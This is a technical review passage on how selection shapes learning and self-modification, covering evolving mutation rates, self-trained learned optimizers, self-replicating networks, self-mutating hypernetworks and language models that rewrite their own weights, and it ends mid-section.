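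They then moved the genomes to a harder grid, where only a tenth of the squares, all far from the centre, scored 1 and the rest scored 0.3. Genomes from the shifting grid reached the high-scoring squares far more often than those from the static grid, which stayed on low-scoring squares near the centre. Genomes from greedy selection and from random drift did even worse, because many of their offspring landed between squares.

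Biologists know a similar effect as survival of the flattest. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works through a version in which the reproduction rate forms a bell-shaped peak of height $f_{\max}$ and width $s$, and mutations have a typical size $\sigma$. With $\nu = \sigma^2/s^2$ and $d$ dimensions, a population living on the peak eventually grows each generation by the factor

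$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}$$

In one dimension, a narrow peak of height 2 with mutations twice as wide as the peak has $\nu = 4$ and a growth factor of 0.83. A peak half as high but ten times as wide has $\nu = 0.04$ and a growth factor of 0.90, so its population eventually dominates. Most offspring of parents on the narrow peak land off it. Selection for the success of descendants can thus produce robustness as easily as it produces learning.

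### The robot arm

The last test of Population-Based Meta Learning used a simulated two-joint arm that had to move its tip to a goal point. Each genome contained a small modular neural network and a separate mutation size for each module. The goal moved every 50 generations, except in the static control. Frans and Witkowski then gave the evolved genomes a new goal and let them adapt for 50 generations. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

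| Method | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Greedy, one survivor | −10.84 | −34.59 |
| Population-based, static goal | −5.20 | −5.20 |
| Random drift | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| From scratch | −2.24 | −9.98 |

The population-based genomes had by far the best average, but the highest single score came from networks that started from scratch. For someone who needs one good controller, the earlier evolution made the result worse. The average also favours a method that has nearly stopped mutating, and the population-based genomes' best and average scores are almost identical. Frans and Witkowski suggest that mutation had probably stopped in a module that was slightly wrong for the new goal. The table has one figure per method and no measure of spread, so it is weak evidence for small differences such as the one between −2.96 and −2.24.

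These genomes had come to encode which of their parts were safe to change. This is a useful but modest form of learning to learn, and it made the best result on this task worse.

### Longer chains of parameters

$R$ is a parameter one level above the score. Lu and colleagues asked whether selection can also reach parameters two, three or more levels up. Their genome is a chain $x^{(0)}, x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(n)}$ in which each parameter changes the one below it:

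$$x^{(i)}_{t+1} = x^{(i)}_t + x^{(i+1)}_t + \text{noise} \quad (i < n), \qquad x^{(n)}_{t+1} = x^{(n)}_t + \text{noise}$$

Selection uses only the score, $x^{(0)}$. This is like the position of a moving object, with $x^{(1)}$ as its speed and $x^{(2)}$ as its acceleration.

Suppose lineage A starts with a score of 10, a speed of 1 and no acceleration. Lineage B starts with a score of 9, a speed of 1 and an acceleration of 1. Without noise, they develop as follows.

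| Generation | Score of A | Speed of A | Score of B | Speed of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 15 | 4 |

B is ahead from generation 3 onwards, and its lead keeps growing. If only the best version survives each generation, B is eliminated before it can take the lead. If two survive and one of them is B, its accelerating improvement eventually puts it ahead.

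Lu and colleagues proved both halves of this in general. Their first theorem is that under top-1 selection, raising a parameter of second or higher order doesn't change a genome's expected number of descendants. After the first selection, the whole population descends from one genome. Acceleration takes two generations to affect the score, so it cannot influence that selection. The theorem excludes speed because speed affects the score after only one generation, and the members of a mixed starting population may differ in speed. Once all the candidates are siblings, though, speed doesn't affect top-1 selection either, for the same reason that $R$ didn't.

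The second theorem says that when more than one genome survives, a larger parameter of any order increases the expected number of descendants. The proof compares two populations with exactly the same mutations, which differ only in that one genome has an $n$th parameter larger by $\delta$:

1. Before generation $n$, all scores in the two populations are the same, because the extra $\delta$ has not yet worked its way down the chain. Selection therefore makes the same choices in both.
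2. At generation $n$, every descendant of the changed genome scores higher by exactly $\delta$, and all the others score the same as before. The changed genome therefore cannot have fewer descendants among the top $k$.
3. With some probability, it has more. Suppose exactly $k$ rivals score between its best descendant's old score and that score plus $\delta$, and the other rivals score lower. Without the extra $\delta$, those $k$ rivals take all the places. With it, the best descendant moves ahead of them and takes one.

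The last step needs two lineages to be alive at the same time, which is impossible with a single survivor.

Simulations agreed with the theorems. With a population of 2,048 and only two survivors per generation, the score grew roughly as a power of time, and each parameter added to the chain raised the exponent by about one. With a single survivor, the expected score hardly depended on the length of the chain.

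In the self-referential version, the last parameter adds itself to itself, so apart from noise it doubles every generation and the score grows exponentially. The doubling is written into the update rule, so this growth is less remarkable than it sounds. Twenty doublings multiply a number by about a million whether or not anything has been learned, and selection only has to discard lineages in which the parameter is negative. Lu and colleagues think that this exact form of self-reference is probably unsuitable for most uses, though a similar idea might make sense in a neural network.

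### When a higher order does worse

A longer chain is not always better. Lu and colleagues also had populations track a moving target. The score was the negative distance between $x^{(0)}$ and a function of time. Each population had 16,384 members, and 1,024 survived each generation. The table gives the average error over 4,096 generations.

| Function to track | One extra parameter | Two | Three |
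|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| $t^2$ | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| $\sin(t)$ | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| $\sin(t\sin(t))$ | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

On the straight line, the error with three extra parameters was about 135 times as large as with one. A line has a constant slope, which a single speed parameter can store, so further parameters probably add only noise. On $\sin(t\sin(t))$, whose frequency keeps changing, each extra parameter reduced the error, which was 2.4 with none. The useful number of learning levels therefore depends on how the target moves, and in these experiments people chose that number.

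### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't establish how strong the selection is. An advantage of the $n$th order doesn't affect the score for $n$ generations, and until then the lineage has to survive on its other merits. It isn't guaranteed a place, since two offspring of lineage A can take both places under top-2 selection. The chain is also a favourable case. Its parameters affect the score through simple addition, so a larger value never does harm, whereas changing how a real network learns can easily make it worse at everything.

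The first theorem also depends on the order of events. *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates* (Doerr, Witt and Yang, 2018) studies a simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the best offspring of each generation and still tunes its own mutation rate while trying to turn a string of zeros and ones into all ones. Each offspring's mutation rate is changed before the offspring is mutated with it, so a good rate improves the score at once. The paper proves that, with enough offspring per generation, this algorithm is as fast as any mutation-based method of its kind can be, up to a constant factor. Top-1 selection therefore fails to favour useful traits only when their effects come after the next selection.

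Doerr and colleagues also advise against letting the parent compete with its offspring. A parent with a high score and a harmful mutation rate would keep producing bad offspring and survive by outscoring them. The algorithm could then take exponential time, even on this easy task.

Both results are relevant to the greedy form of FME, which runs only the best network so far. The theorem of Lu and colleagues suggests that this form would not select for traits that help only in later runs. It could still favour some ways of learning, because a network modifies itself during the run that determines its score. The trap that Doerr and colleagues describe may be the bigger problem. FME never removes a network for having bad descendants, so a high-scoring network that damages itself whenever it runs could use up all the running time.

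Kirsch and Schmidhuber's experiments used the bucket scheme, in which even the top bucket can hold several lineages. They did not compare it with the greedy form, so there is no direct evidence on how many survivors FME needs.

Harris gives a more general account of what selection favours in the long run among AI systems that design their successors. A system's lineage exponent is the average growth factor of its line of descendants per generation, over an unlimited future. If one line doubles every generation while another stands still for one generation and triples from then on, their exponents are 2 and 3. The first line is ahead by 4 to 3 after two generations but behind by 8 to 9 after three, and its share of the population eventually shrinks towards zero. In this model, a line with a small share is never cut off. Top-1 selection violates this condition.

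Harris also proves that average fitness need not rise. Mutations in biology are small and roughly reversible, but a system that designs its successor may produce something quite different, and nothing in the model prevents a whole line of successors from getting steadily worse. Fitness does approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper bound and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, meaning one that does not change.

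### The best time to copy and the best time to judge

Selection can also fail by copying a system at the wrong moment. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) considers systems whose weights keep changing while they run, according to fixed and partly random laws. Random mutation is a poor way to improve a large network, because the gain from a single step shrinks in proportion to the number of weights. A network that confined its own changes to a few useful directions would avoid much of this problem, so selecting for that ability would be valuable. But the ability improves performance only after a delay, and the network may have lost it by then.

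Yom illustrates this with two equations. A hidden quantity $z$, which stands for the ability to improve, drifts back towards zero while random shocks push it around. The measurable performance $y$ grows when $z$ is high:

$$dz = -z\,dt + dW, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + z^3$$

The term $dW$ stands for the random shocks. In ten simulated runs from $z = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the best run's $z$ peaked at a time of about 0.25, but the runs' performances were easiest to tell apart at about 1. Without shocks, $z$ would have fallen to 0.78 by the first time and to 0.37 by the second. Copying the winner at time 1 therefore copies a system that has already lost much of the $z$ that made it win. Copying it when its performance peaked, at about 0.6, would also have been too late.

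Yom's solution is to save a copy of each variant at an early mutation time, let the variant keep running, and judge it at a later evaluation time. The next generation starts from the winner's saved copy. Because a variant may develop differently each time, the algorithm runs each saved copy more than once and averages the results.

FME does nearly the opposite, since it keeps each network as it is at the end of the run used to evaluate it, including any damage that occurred late in that run.

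Yom's algorithm keeps only one winner per generation, but the top-1 theorem doesn't apply to it because the variants have time to develop before selection. In the example of the two lineages, a judge who looked only at generation 0 would keep A, while one who let both run to generation 3 would prefer B, by 15 to 13, and could then go back to B's saved copy. Waiting can thus replace some of the diversity that other methods need, but it requires longer simulations. A method that keeps several lineages also gives variants time to develop, but spreads that time over several generations.

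The best mutation and evaluation times are unknown in advance and may change during training. Yom proposes testing each variant over many timescales at once, which adds only a logarithmic overhead compared with knowing the right one. Yom also proposes an outer loop to tune the times, but expects the loop's own learning rate to need careful tuning by hand. Yom tested no trained network. The evidence for the timing problem comes from the simulation of the two equations, and Yom leaves the design of suitable networks for later work.

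### Mutation rates that shrink too far

The most serious evidence against relying on selection to improve learning comes from *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008), which predates all of these proposals. The study used Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that perform logic operations run faster and so leave more offspring. Each population had 3,600 programs, and many lineages could coexist.

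Clune and colleagues first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations each. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let the rate evolve, starting either far below the best rate or at 10. In both cases it ended far below the best rate, and the populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down.

Fitness at the best fixed rate reached about $10^{14.5}$ times that of the original program. With evolving rates, it reached only about $10^{4.6}$ times when the rates started high and $10^{1.2}$ times when they started low. The result held when Clune and colleagues changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded operations and the way the rates mutated. It also held when the rewarded operations changed periodically, so a large population in a changing environment is not enough for evolving rates to match the best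 fixed rate.

Clune and colleagues had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs without mutation drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. They won because most mutations harm a lineage immediately, while the benefits of a rare good mutation may come much later.

How much later the benefit of mutation arrives depends on the fitness landscape, which represents fitness as height over all possible genomes. On a smooth landscape, a series of small improvements leads to the top. On a rugged one, valleys of low fitness separate the peaks. Clune and colleagues built simple landscapes with valleys of adjustable width. With no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value. As the valley widened, the best rate went up, because a lineage needed several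 mutations at once to cross it, but the evolved rate went down. A lower rate makes crossings rarer, which gives even lower rates more time to take over.

To test whether the waiting was responsible, they had programs with the best rate, 0.24, compete against programs with a rate of 0.06 on a landscape with a wide valley. When all the programs started on the lower peak, the 0.24 rate took over in 149 of 250 runs and the 0.06 rate in 24, while the rest stayed undecided. When they removed the waiting by starting a single program with the 0.24 rate on the far side of the valley, that rate took over in 242 runs and the 0.06 rate in none.

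The same consideration explains most of the apparent conflict with Frans and Witkowski. In the two-number world, the landscape is a straight slope, and larger mutations bring a benefit in the next generation. On the shifting grid, a single jump of the right length reaches another square. In Avida, useful changes often take many steps. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a model of protein evolution by Earl and Deem in which selection also favoured large rearrangements over single mutations when the environment changed faster or by a larger amount.

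### Judging a mutation rate by its best result

Engineers have met the same problem in evolutionary algorithms that attach a mutation rate to each solution. Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, confirmed that such rates work well on smooth test functions but become too small on rugged ones, where they can stop the search. Their remedy is to apply each rate to a group of solutions and select rates only by the best improvement in each group.

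Suppose a small rate changes the scores of three offspring by −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and a large rate changes the scores of three others by −5, −4 and +2. The small rate has the better average (0 against about −2.3), but the large rate produces the largest improvement (+2 against +0.1). The best result matters more for an evolving population because selection will discard the failures.

Kumar and colleagues proved that mutation rates judged by the best of several offspring shouldn't shrink to zero while there is still a slope to climb. When mutations are very small, any smooth stretch of the landscape is close to a straight slope, so gains and losses cancel on average and a tiny rate appears no better than zero. The best of several offspring is still expected to improve in proportion to the rate, so a small amount of mutation is always better than none by that measure.

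The group method did well on most tasks, including the Ackley function, which has many local minima and a lowest value of 0. In 30 dimensions and with a widely scattered starting population, it reached 1.0, compared with 2.7 for the best fixed rate and 11.0 for ordinary self-adapting rates. A version that judged each group by its average ended at 15.6, which is strong evidence that the method works because it judges each group by its best result. The rates the group method found also stayed close to those of a method that looked 100 generations ahead before choosing.

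For evolving networks to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, the group method did worse than an old rule that raises the mutation rate whenever more than a fifth of mutations help. It also failed on MountainCar, where a weak car must get out of a valley. Reward is rare there, so selection had almost no information for comparing rates. On a straight slope, the rates correctly grew without limit, since larger steps are always better there. The worlds of Frans and Witkowski's two-number genome and Lu and colleagues' chain have slopes of this kind, so selection for faster change is easiest to find there.

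The remedy also brings back a small outer loop, which population-based selection was supposed to make unnecessary. The loop runs alongside the evolution of the solutions and gives mutation rates their own population, selection rule and score, all designed by people. A fixed factor determines how much the rates themselves can mutate.

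## Optimizers that train themselves and networks that mutate themselves

In two other systems, unlike in the group method, the members of the population produce the variation. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) had ten neural networks train one another to be optimizers. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) evolved networks that generate the random changes made to their own offspring. Neither system uses Adam or any other hand-designed optimizer, but in both, people wrote the rule that determines which versions survive.

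### How a learned optimizer works

A learned optimizer is a neural network that turns gradients into weight changes, in place of a fixed formula such as gradient descent. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, write the general rule as

$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t - U\big(\nabla \ell_t(\phi^t), \ldots;\, \theta\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the model in training, $\ell_t$ for its loss at step $t$ and $\theta$ for the weights of the optimizer. The dots stand for other inputs, such as running averages of past gradients or the current loss. Plain gradient descent is the special case in which $U$ is $\alpha$ times the gradient. The same small network usually handles every weight of the model separately, so it can train models of different sizes.

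The 2021 optimizers were based on a design from *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020). A recurrent network reads summary statistics for each weight matrix and passes information to a small feed-forward network, which outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, for every weight. The weight changes by $e^a b$. The sign of $b$ gives the direction, and $a$ lets the size vary over many orders of magnitude. With $b = 0.2$, the change is about 0.01 if $a = -3$ and about 0.000009 if $a = -10$.

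The inner loop applies the optimizer to a task, and the outer loop adjusts $\theta$ so that the optimizer does better. In principle, backpropagation through the whole inner run gives the gradient for $\theta$. This is expensive, and the outer loss is so jagged that it is hard to optimize this way. In 2020, Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies instead, which estimate a gradient from trial runs. The method adds a small random vector $\varepsilon$ to $\theta$, subtracts the same vector from $\theta$, and compares the losses $L$ of the two versions. Averaged over many random vectors, the estimate is

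$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon\,\big(L(\theta+\varepsilon) - L(\theta-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise. Suppose $\theta$ is a single number, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, and the two losses are 2.31 and 2.35. The estimate is then −2, so raising $\theta$ should lower the loss.

An optimizer still has to turn an estimated gradient into a change, and in 2020 Metz and colleagues used Adam for this. They then tested whether a finished learned optimizer could replace Adam and train a new one from scratch. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 outer steps, the length of the inner runs it had trained on, and then got worse. They compare this to the first time a compiler can compile itself. But Adam had trained the optimizer that replaced it, so the process still depended on a hand-designed rule.

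### Ten random optimizers

The 2021 experiment removed Adam from this earlier generation too. It started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and arranged the learning in three nested layers:

1. In the base layer, a learned optimizer trains an ordinary model, such as an image classifier or a small language model.
2. In the middle layer, another optimizer from the population, called the outer-optimizer, updates the weights of the one in the base layer.
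3. In the top layer, population-based training decides which optimizers survive and which outer-optimizer trains each of them.

Each update in one layer requires many steps in the layer below. Population-based training runs several training processes side by side and replaces the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) used it to improve weights and hyperparameters together, which gives a schedule of hyperparameter values over the course of training.

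About every three hours, Metz and colleagues picked two of the ten optimizers at random and compared them on 100 tasks. They kept the weights of the better one and the outer-optimizer that had been training it. They then switched to a different outer-optimizer from the population with 50% probability. They also drew a new number of inner steps between gradient computations, from 200, 300, 400 or 800, with 10% probability.

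This arrangement partly rewards an optimizer for training other optimizers well. Its own score measures only how well it trains ordinary models, but if the optimizers it trains win their comparisons, it stays in use as their outer-optimizer.

Random optimizers can get started because they receive gradients, and a random response to a gradient will sometimes point downhill. If each optimizer multiplied the gradient by a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, about half of them would lower the loss, at least with small steps. The chance that all ten would raise it is about one in a thousand. Real networks respond in more complicated ways, but selection can still start from a few that work slightly.

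The run took ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours. Ten days is enough time for about 80 rounds of comparison. At first, the optimizers diverged or learned slowly. After several days, they matched Adam with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. Training then sped up, and the optimizers ended up better than Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task, even though that tuning takes many trial runs per task and a learned optimizer gets only one.

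That is a strong result for networks that began at random, but the short paper reports only one population and tests it only on the kinds of tasks it trained on. The paper also doesn't compare self-training with using Adam to train the same optimizers on the same computing budget, so whether self-training helps or hurts is unknown.

Metz and colleagues attribute the acceleration to positive feedback, in which optimizers become better at training optimizers as they improve. The curves fit this explanation, but progress also often starts slowly and then speeds up when the optimizer never changes. Freezing the outer-optimizers halfway through and measuring whether progress slowed would have tested the explanation directly.

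### The parts that people supplied

Metz and colleagues' claim that they used no hand-designed optimizer holds for the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, but people wrote the procedures that produced the gradients. The base layer needs the gradient of each model's loss, and the middle layer needs a gradient for the optimizer's weights. The networks learned how to use these gradients, but did not have to discover which direction lowers the loss.

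The networks in fitness-monotonic execution had no such help. That is probably a large part of why the ten optimizers became competitive while Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks learned only very small tasks, though the difference in computing power was also enormous.

The architecture also contains human knowledge. In the 2020 design, the optimizer's inputs include running averages like those in momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, and it scales them much as RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam, does. People also chose the training tasks, the measure of success and the constants of population-based training. Population-based training, the top layer, counts as an outer optimizer only if the term covers selection as well as weight changes.

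### Learned optimizers since 2021

The 2021 paper assumed that an optimizer able to handle a wide enough range of tasks could also train itself. Evidence from the following year counts against this. VeLO, a much larger learned optimizer, took about 4,000 TPU-months to train (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks), and its training tasks included learned optimizers. On all 83 tasks of a test suite that Metz and colleagues built, VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must be given the planned number of training steps in advance.

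VeLO was much less successful at training other optimizers. In three small tests with estimated gradients, it matched or beat Adam twice and diverged once. Metz and colleagues then used about 4,000 machines to have VeLO train a network with the same design as VeLO, and the training quickly diverged. VeLO could train the simpler 2020 design, which kept improving. They concluded that training an optimizer is too unlike VeLO's other tasks, and that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". They also judged the self-trained optimizers of 2020 and 2021 too unreliable to be the only tool for training new ones.

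Learned optimizers have since become more useful and need much less compute to train. *PyLO* (2025) made several of them available in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and found that VeLO reached a lower final loss than Adam on a language model with 355 million parameters. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO fails on models with more than about 600 million parameters. The update rule introduced in *Celo2* took 4.5 GPU-hours to train on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, yet it was competitive with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

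Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained an improved learned optimizer in less than seven GPU-hours. It beat well-tuned AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer trained only on 160-step runs that generalized to language-model training of 100,000 steps.

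These gains came from adding more human design. In Celo2, the user sets the step size, because a version that also learned its step-size schedule failed on large tasks. Celo2 also borrows a processing step from Muon and leaves some of the model's weights to AdamW. Huang and colleagues use AdamW to train their optimizer, which begins by imitating AdamW or Muon and gradually switches to lowering the loss by itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which designers specify the outer procedure and the optimizers it produces do not change it.

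No larger version of the 2021 population experiment seems to have followed. Some recent work instead uses language models to improve optimizers. In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), for example, agents rewrite an optimizer while it is training a model.

### Networks that copy their own weights

The ten optimizers changed one another's weights, but an outside program copied the winners. Other researchers have tried to build copying into the network itself. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained networks to output their own weights. The title refers to quines, which are computer programs that print their own source code.

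A network has far more weights than outputs, so Chang and Lipson had theirs produce one weight at a time. The input is the weight's address, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that weight's position, and the output is the network's estimate of the weight. With 20,100 weights, the input has 20,100 entries. The layer that reads this input would add more weights than there are entries, and each would need an address too. Chang and Lipson avoided this by giving that layer fixed random weights that the network does not have to reproduce.

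The copying error is the sum of the squared differences between the real and the estimated weights. In 100 rounds, gradient-based training reduced it from 90.16 to 32.10. A second method, called regeneration, replaces every weight with the network's estimate of it. When Chang and Lipson alternated regeneration with gradient-based training, the error fell to 0.86 after ten rounds, an average difference of 0.0065 per weight.

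Regeneration alone quickly shrank all the weights to zero. A network of zeros copies itself perfectly but does nothing else, so accurate copying alone doesn't make a network useful. Chang and Lipson therefore trained a similar network both to copy itself and to classify handwritten digits. It classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only to classify. Its copying error fell briefly, then grew because training favoured classification.

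Imperfect copying is a problem when the copies have to make further copies. Pedersen and colleagues say such quines become infertile, meaning that after some generations the errors destroy their ability to do the other task. They credit *Recursively Fertile Self-Replicating Neural Agents* (Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev, 2021) with solving this by training networks so that a slightly altered parent still produces a child close to the original. The child received an exact copy of part of the network, and the network generated the rest. But the variation among the children followed transformations that training had specified in advance, so the networks did not control it.

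Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained networks by gradient descent to classify images and to copy a binary string that encoded each network's own architecture and hyperparameters. Mutations came from errors in copying this string.

### A network that writes its own mutations

Pedersen and colleagues avoid infertility in their networks by having an outside program make an exact copy of the parent. The parent network generates only the changes to that copy.

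Their system builds on the hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. A graph hypernetwork can do this for different architectures because its input is a diagram of the target network, in which each node is a component such as a layer. It gives each node a list of numbers based on the node's type, adjusts these lists according to how the nodes connect, and turns each list into that node's weights.

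The self-referential version has two output parts. The deterministic part reads the diagram of a policy network, which controls an agent such as a simulated robot, and writes that network's weights. The agent's score then becomes the score of the hypernetwork. The stochastic part reads the diagram of the hypernetwork itself and writes random changes to a copy. An offspring arises in five steps:

1. An outside program copies the parent exactly.
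2. The parent processes its own diagram, which gives a list of numbers for each of its nodes.
3. A small network turns each list into a set of standard deviations. The system then draws a random vector $z$ with those standard deviations and a mean of zero.
4. A fixed random output layer $B$ turns $z$ into a proposed change for every weight in the node. In most of the experiments, the system limited each proposed change to between −0.1 and 0.1.
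5. The system multiplies the proposed changes by the node's mutation rate $r$, adds a little constant noise $\varepsilon$, and adds the result to the copy.

For the weights $\theta$ of one node, this amounts to

$$\theta' = \theta + r\,\text{clip}(Bz) + \varepsilon$$

where clip stands for the limit in step 4.

The output layer has to be fixed for the same reason as the input layer of the quine. A layer that turns 32 numbers into 1,000 weights contains 32,000 weights. If the hypernetwork had to change those as well, it would need an output layer 32 times as large, which would also need changing, and so on. Fixed random numbers end this regress but restrict the mutations, because every proposed change to a node, apart from the clipping, is a mixture of the same few random patterns.

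The mutation rate also comes from the parent's own weights, so offspring inherit it with changes. For each node, the network computes five numbers between 0 and 1 and uses the largest as the rate. Mutation stops only if all five are close to zero, and raising any one of them restarts it.

The constant noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.001, keeps mutation from stopping permanently. Without it, a network whose mutation rates had all reached zero would produce only exact copies, and no descendant could raise the rates again. A population could plausibly drift towards this state, because Clune and colleagues found that evolving mutation rates tend to become too small. The noise also produces weight changes that the fixed output layer cannot.

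The graph hypernetwork can determine which of its parts vary and by how much, but it can't direct these changes toward an improvement, because $z$ has a mean of zero and every change is exactly as likely as its opposite. It also receives no reward while it writes the changes. A self-referential weight matrix, by contrast, can respond to labels or rewards in its input during a run. The graph hypernetwork therefore mutates itself without learning from its own experience, and any improvement depends on selection.

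### Reversed controls and a walking robot

In each generation, the best third of the population survives, and each survivor produces two offspring. The system scores both parents and offspring, so a previously successful network loses its place if the task changes and its behaviour no longer works. Because many networks survive, selection can also favour a mutation rate whose benefits appear only in later offspring.

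Two of the three main tests change the task during the run. In CartPole-Switch, the agent balances a pole on a cart with normal controls for 600 generations. The controls then reverse, so the output for left moves the cart right. They switch back at generation 1,000, and the run ends at generation 1,500. LunarLander-Switch reverses the order of a landing craft's four actions at generation 600 and restores it at generation 1,000. During the reversal, the output for "do nothing" fires an engine, and the output for that engine does nothing. In the third test, Ant-v5, a four-legged robot has to learn to walk, and the task stays the same for all 1,000 generations.

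| Test | Population | Survivors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-Switch | 30 | 10 | Perfect score again after both switches in all ten runs |
| LunarLander-Switch | 300 | 100 | Quick return to high scores in all three runs |
| Ant-v5 | 150 | 50 | Over 2,000 points out of about 4,000 |

In CartPole-Switch, performance collapsed after each reversal, but within a few generations most runs again produced a network that balanced the pole for the maximum 500 steps. The best policy in Kirsch and Schmidhuber's CartPole test lasted about 100 steps.

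Pedersen and colleagues also ran five other evolutionary methods on this test, ten times each. Two, OpenES and CMA-ES, sample new solutions around a moving centre. The third is a simple genetic algorithm with a shrinking mutation rate. The last two adapt their mutation rates. One attaches a rate to each solution, and the other is the group method of Kumar and colleagues. All five found good policies before the first switch, but none recovered consistently after both switches. OpenES scored well at the end only because it had never left its original solution, which became correct again when the controls switched back.

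On Ant-v5, the populations first reached about 1,000 points, which the robot earns by standing still without falling over. They later learned to walk. Scores were still rising when the runs ended, so the final scores may understate what the method can do.

In a simpler test on a grid, where the best location moved halfway through, Pedersen and colleagues traced the networks' ancestry. The line of the first half's best network died out, and the best network of the second half came from a parallel branch that had split off before the move. A method that kept only the best network at each point might have lost that branch.

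### Self-reference or a different encoding

The CartPole comparison shows that the whole system adapts better than the five alternatives, but it doesn't show that self-reference is the reason. The systems also differ in what they change. The other methods change the policy's weights directly, while Pedersen and colleagues change a hypernetwork that then writes those weights.

This could matter a great deal when the controls reverse. The CartPole policy has one hidden layer of 32 units and two outputs, so 64 connections lead to the actions. A direct method has to change many of them together to swap left and right. In a hypernetwork, a small change to the numbers that describe the output node can alter all 64 at once. A few mutations may therefore be enough to produce a suitable reversal, whatever generates them.

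The group method of Kumar and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. Its populations varied far more than those of any other method, yet it did not recover reliably. The amount of variation was therefore not enough, and its form probably mattered. That form could come from the hypernetwork, the learned mutations or both.

None of the five baselines separates the effect of the encoding from the effect of self-written mutations. A better comparison would use the same graph hypernetwork but draw its mutations from an ordinary random distribution, once at a fixed rate and once at an inherited rate. If the fixed-rate version recovered as quickly as the self-referential one, the advantage would come from the encoding. If only the self-referential version recovered, the case for self-written mutations would be much stronger.

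The claim that the networks learn to control their mutation rates has a similar problem. Pedersen and colleagues found that the average distance between members of a population rose after each switch and fell after a breakthrough. They interpret this as the networks exploring more when they need to and less when they have found something good. But the distance would probably rise and fall like this even at a constant mutation rate. When all networks perform badly, selection favors none of them strongly, so many branches survive. After one network makes a breakthrough, its close relatives soon take over the population. Measurements of the evolved mutation rates would be better evidence.

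The tests are also small. The policies have one to three hidden layers of 32 units, and Pedersen and colleagues compare their system with other methods only on CartPole. A population of 30 is a difficult setting for OpenES, which estimates a gradient from its samples. Even at equal population sizes, the methods use different amounts of computation, because generating a mutation with a hypernetwork takes much more computation than drawing random numbers, as an ordinary method does.

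The two output layers grow steeply with the size of the policy. The deterministic output layer must be large enough for the largest component of the policy, and the stochastic output layer must be large enough for the largest component of the hypernetwork, which is usually the deterministic output layer. Suppose each output layer takes 32 numbers as input. A policy layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, so the deterministic output layer must have 32 million weights. Generating changes for those 32 million weights then requires about a billion fixed random numbers in the stochastic output layer.

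Pedersen and colleagues suggest using fixed random numbers in the deterministic output layer as well. This would make the hypernetwork much smaller, but it could no longer change the layer that generates the policy.

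## Language models that edit their own weights or their own optimizer

The hypernetworks of Pedersen and colleagues cannot direct their mutations toward better performance, because they receive no information about their performance when they generate the mutations. A large language model can read that information as text. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models from the open Qwen3.5 family their own weights, their graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs. Each model then had to improve at mathematics by writing new values for its weights, without gradients or an optimizer.

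Shortly before, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) had shown that the frontier model GPT-6 Astra could improve a much smaller Qwen model in this way, raising its score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the work of Fan and colleagues, the model edits itself. Unlike earlier networks that rewrite their weights at every step by a fixed formula, it spends hours writing and testing code for a single change.

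### One session

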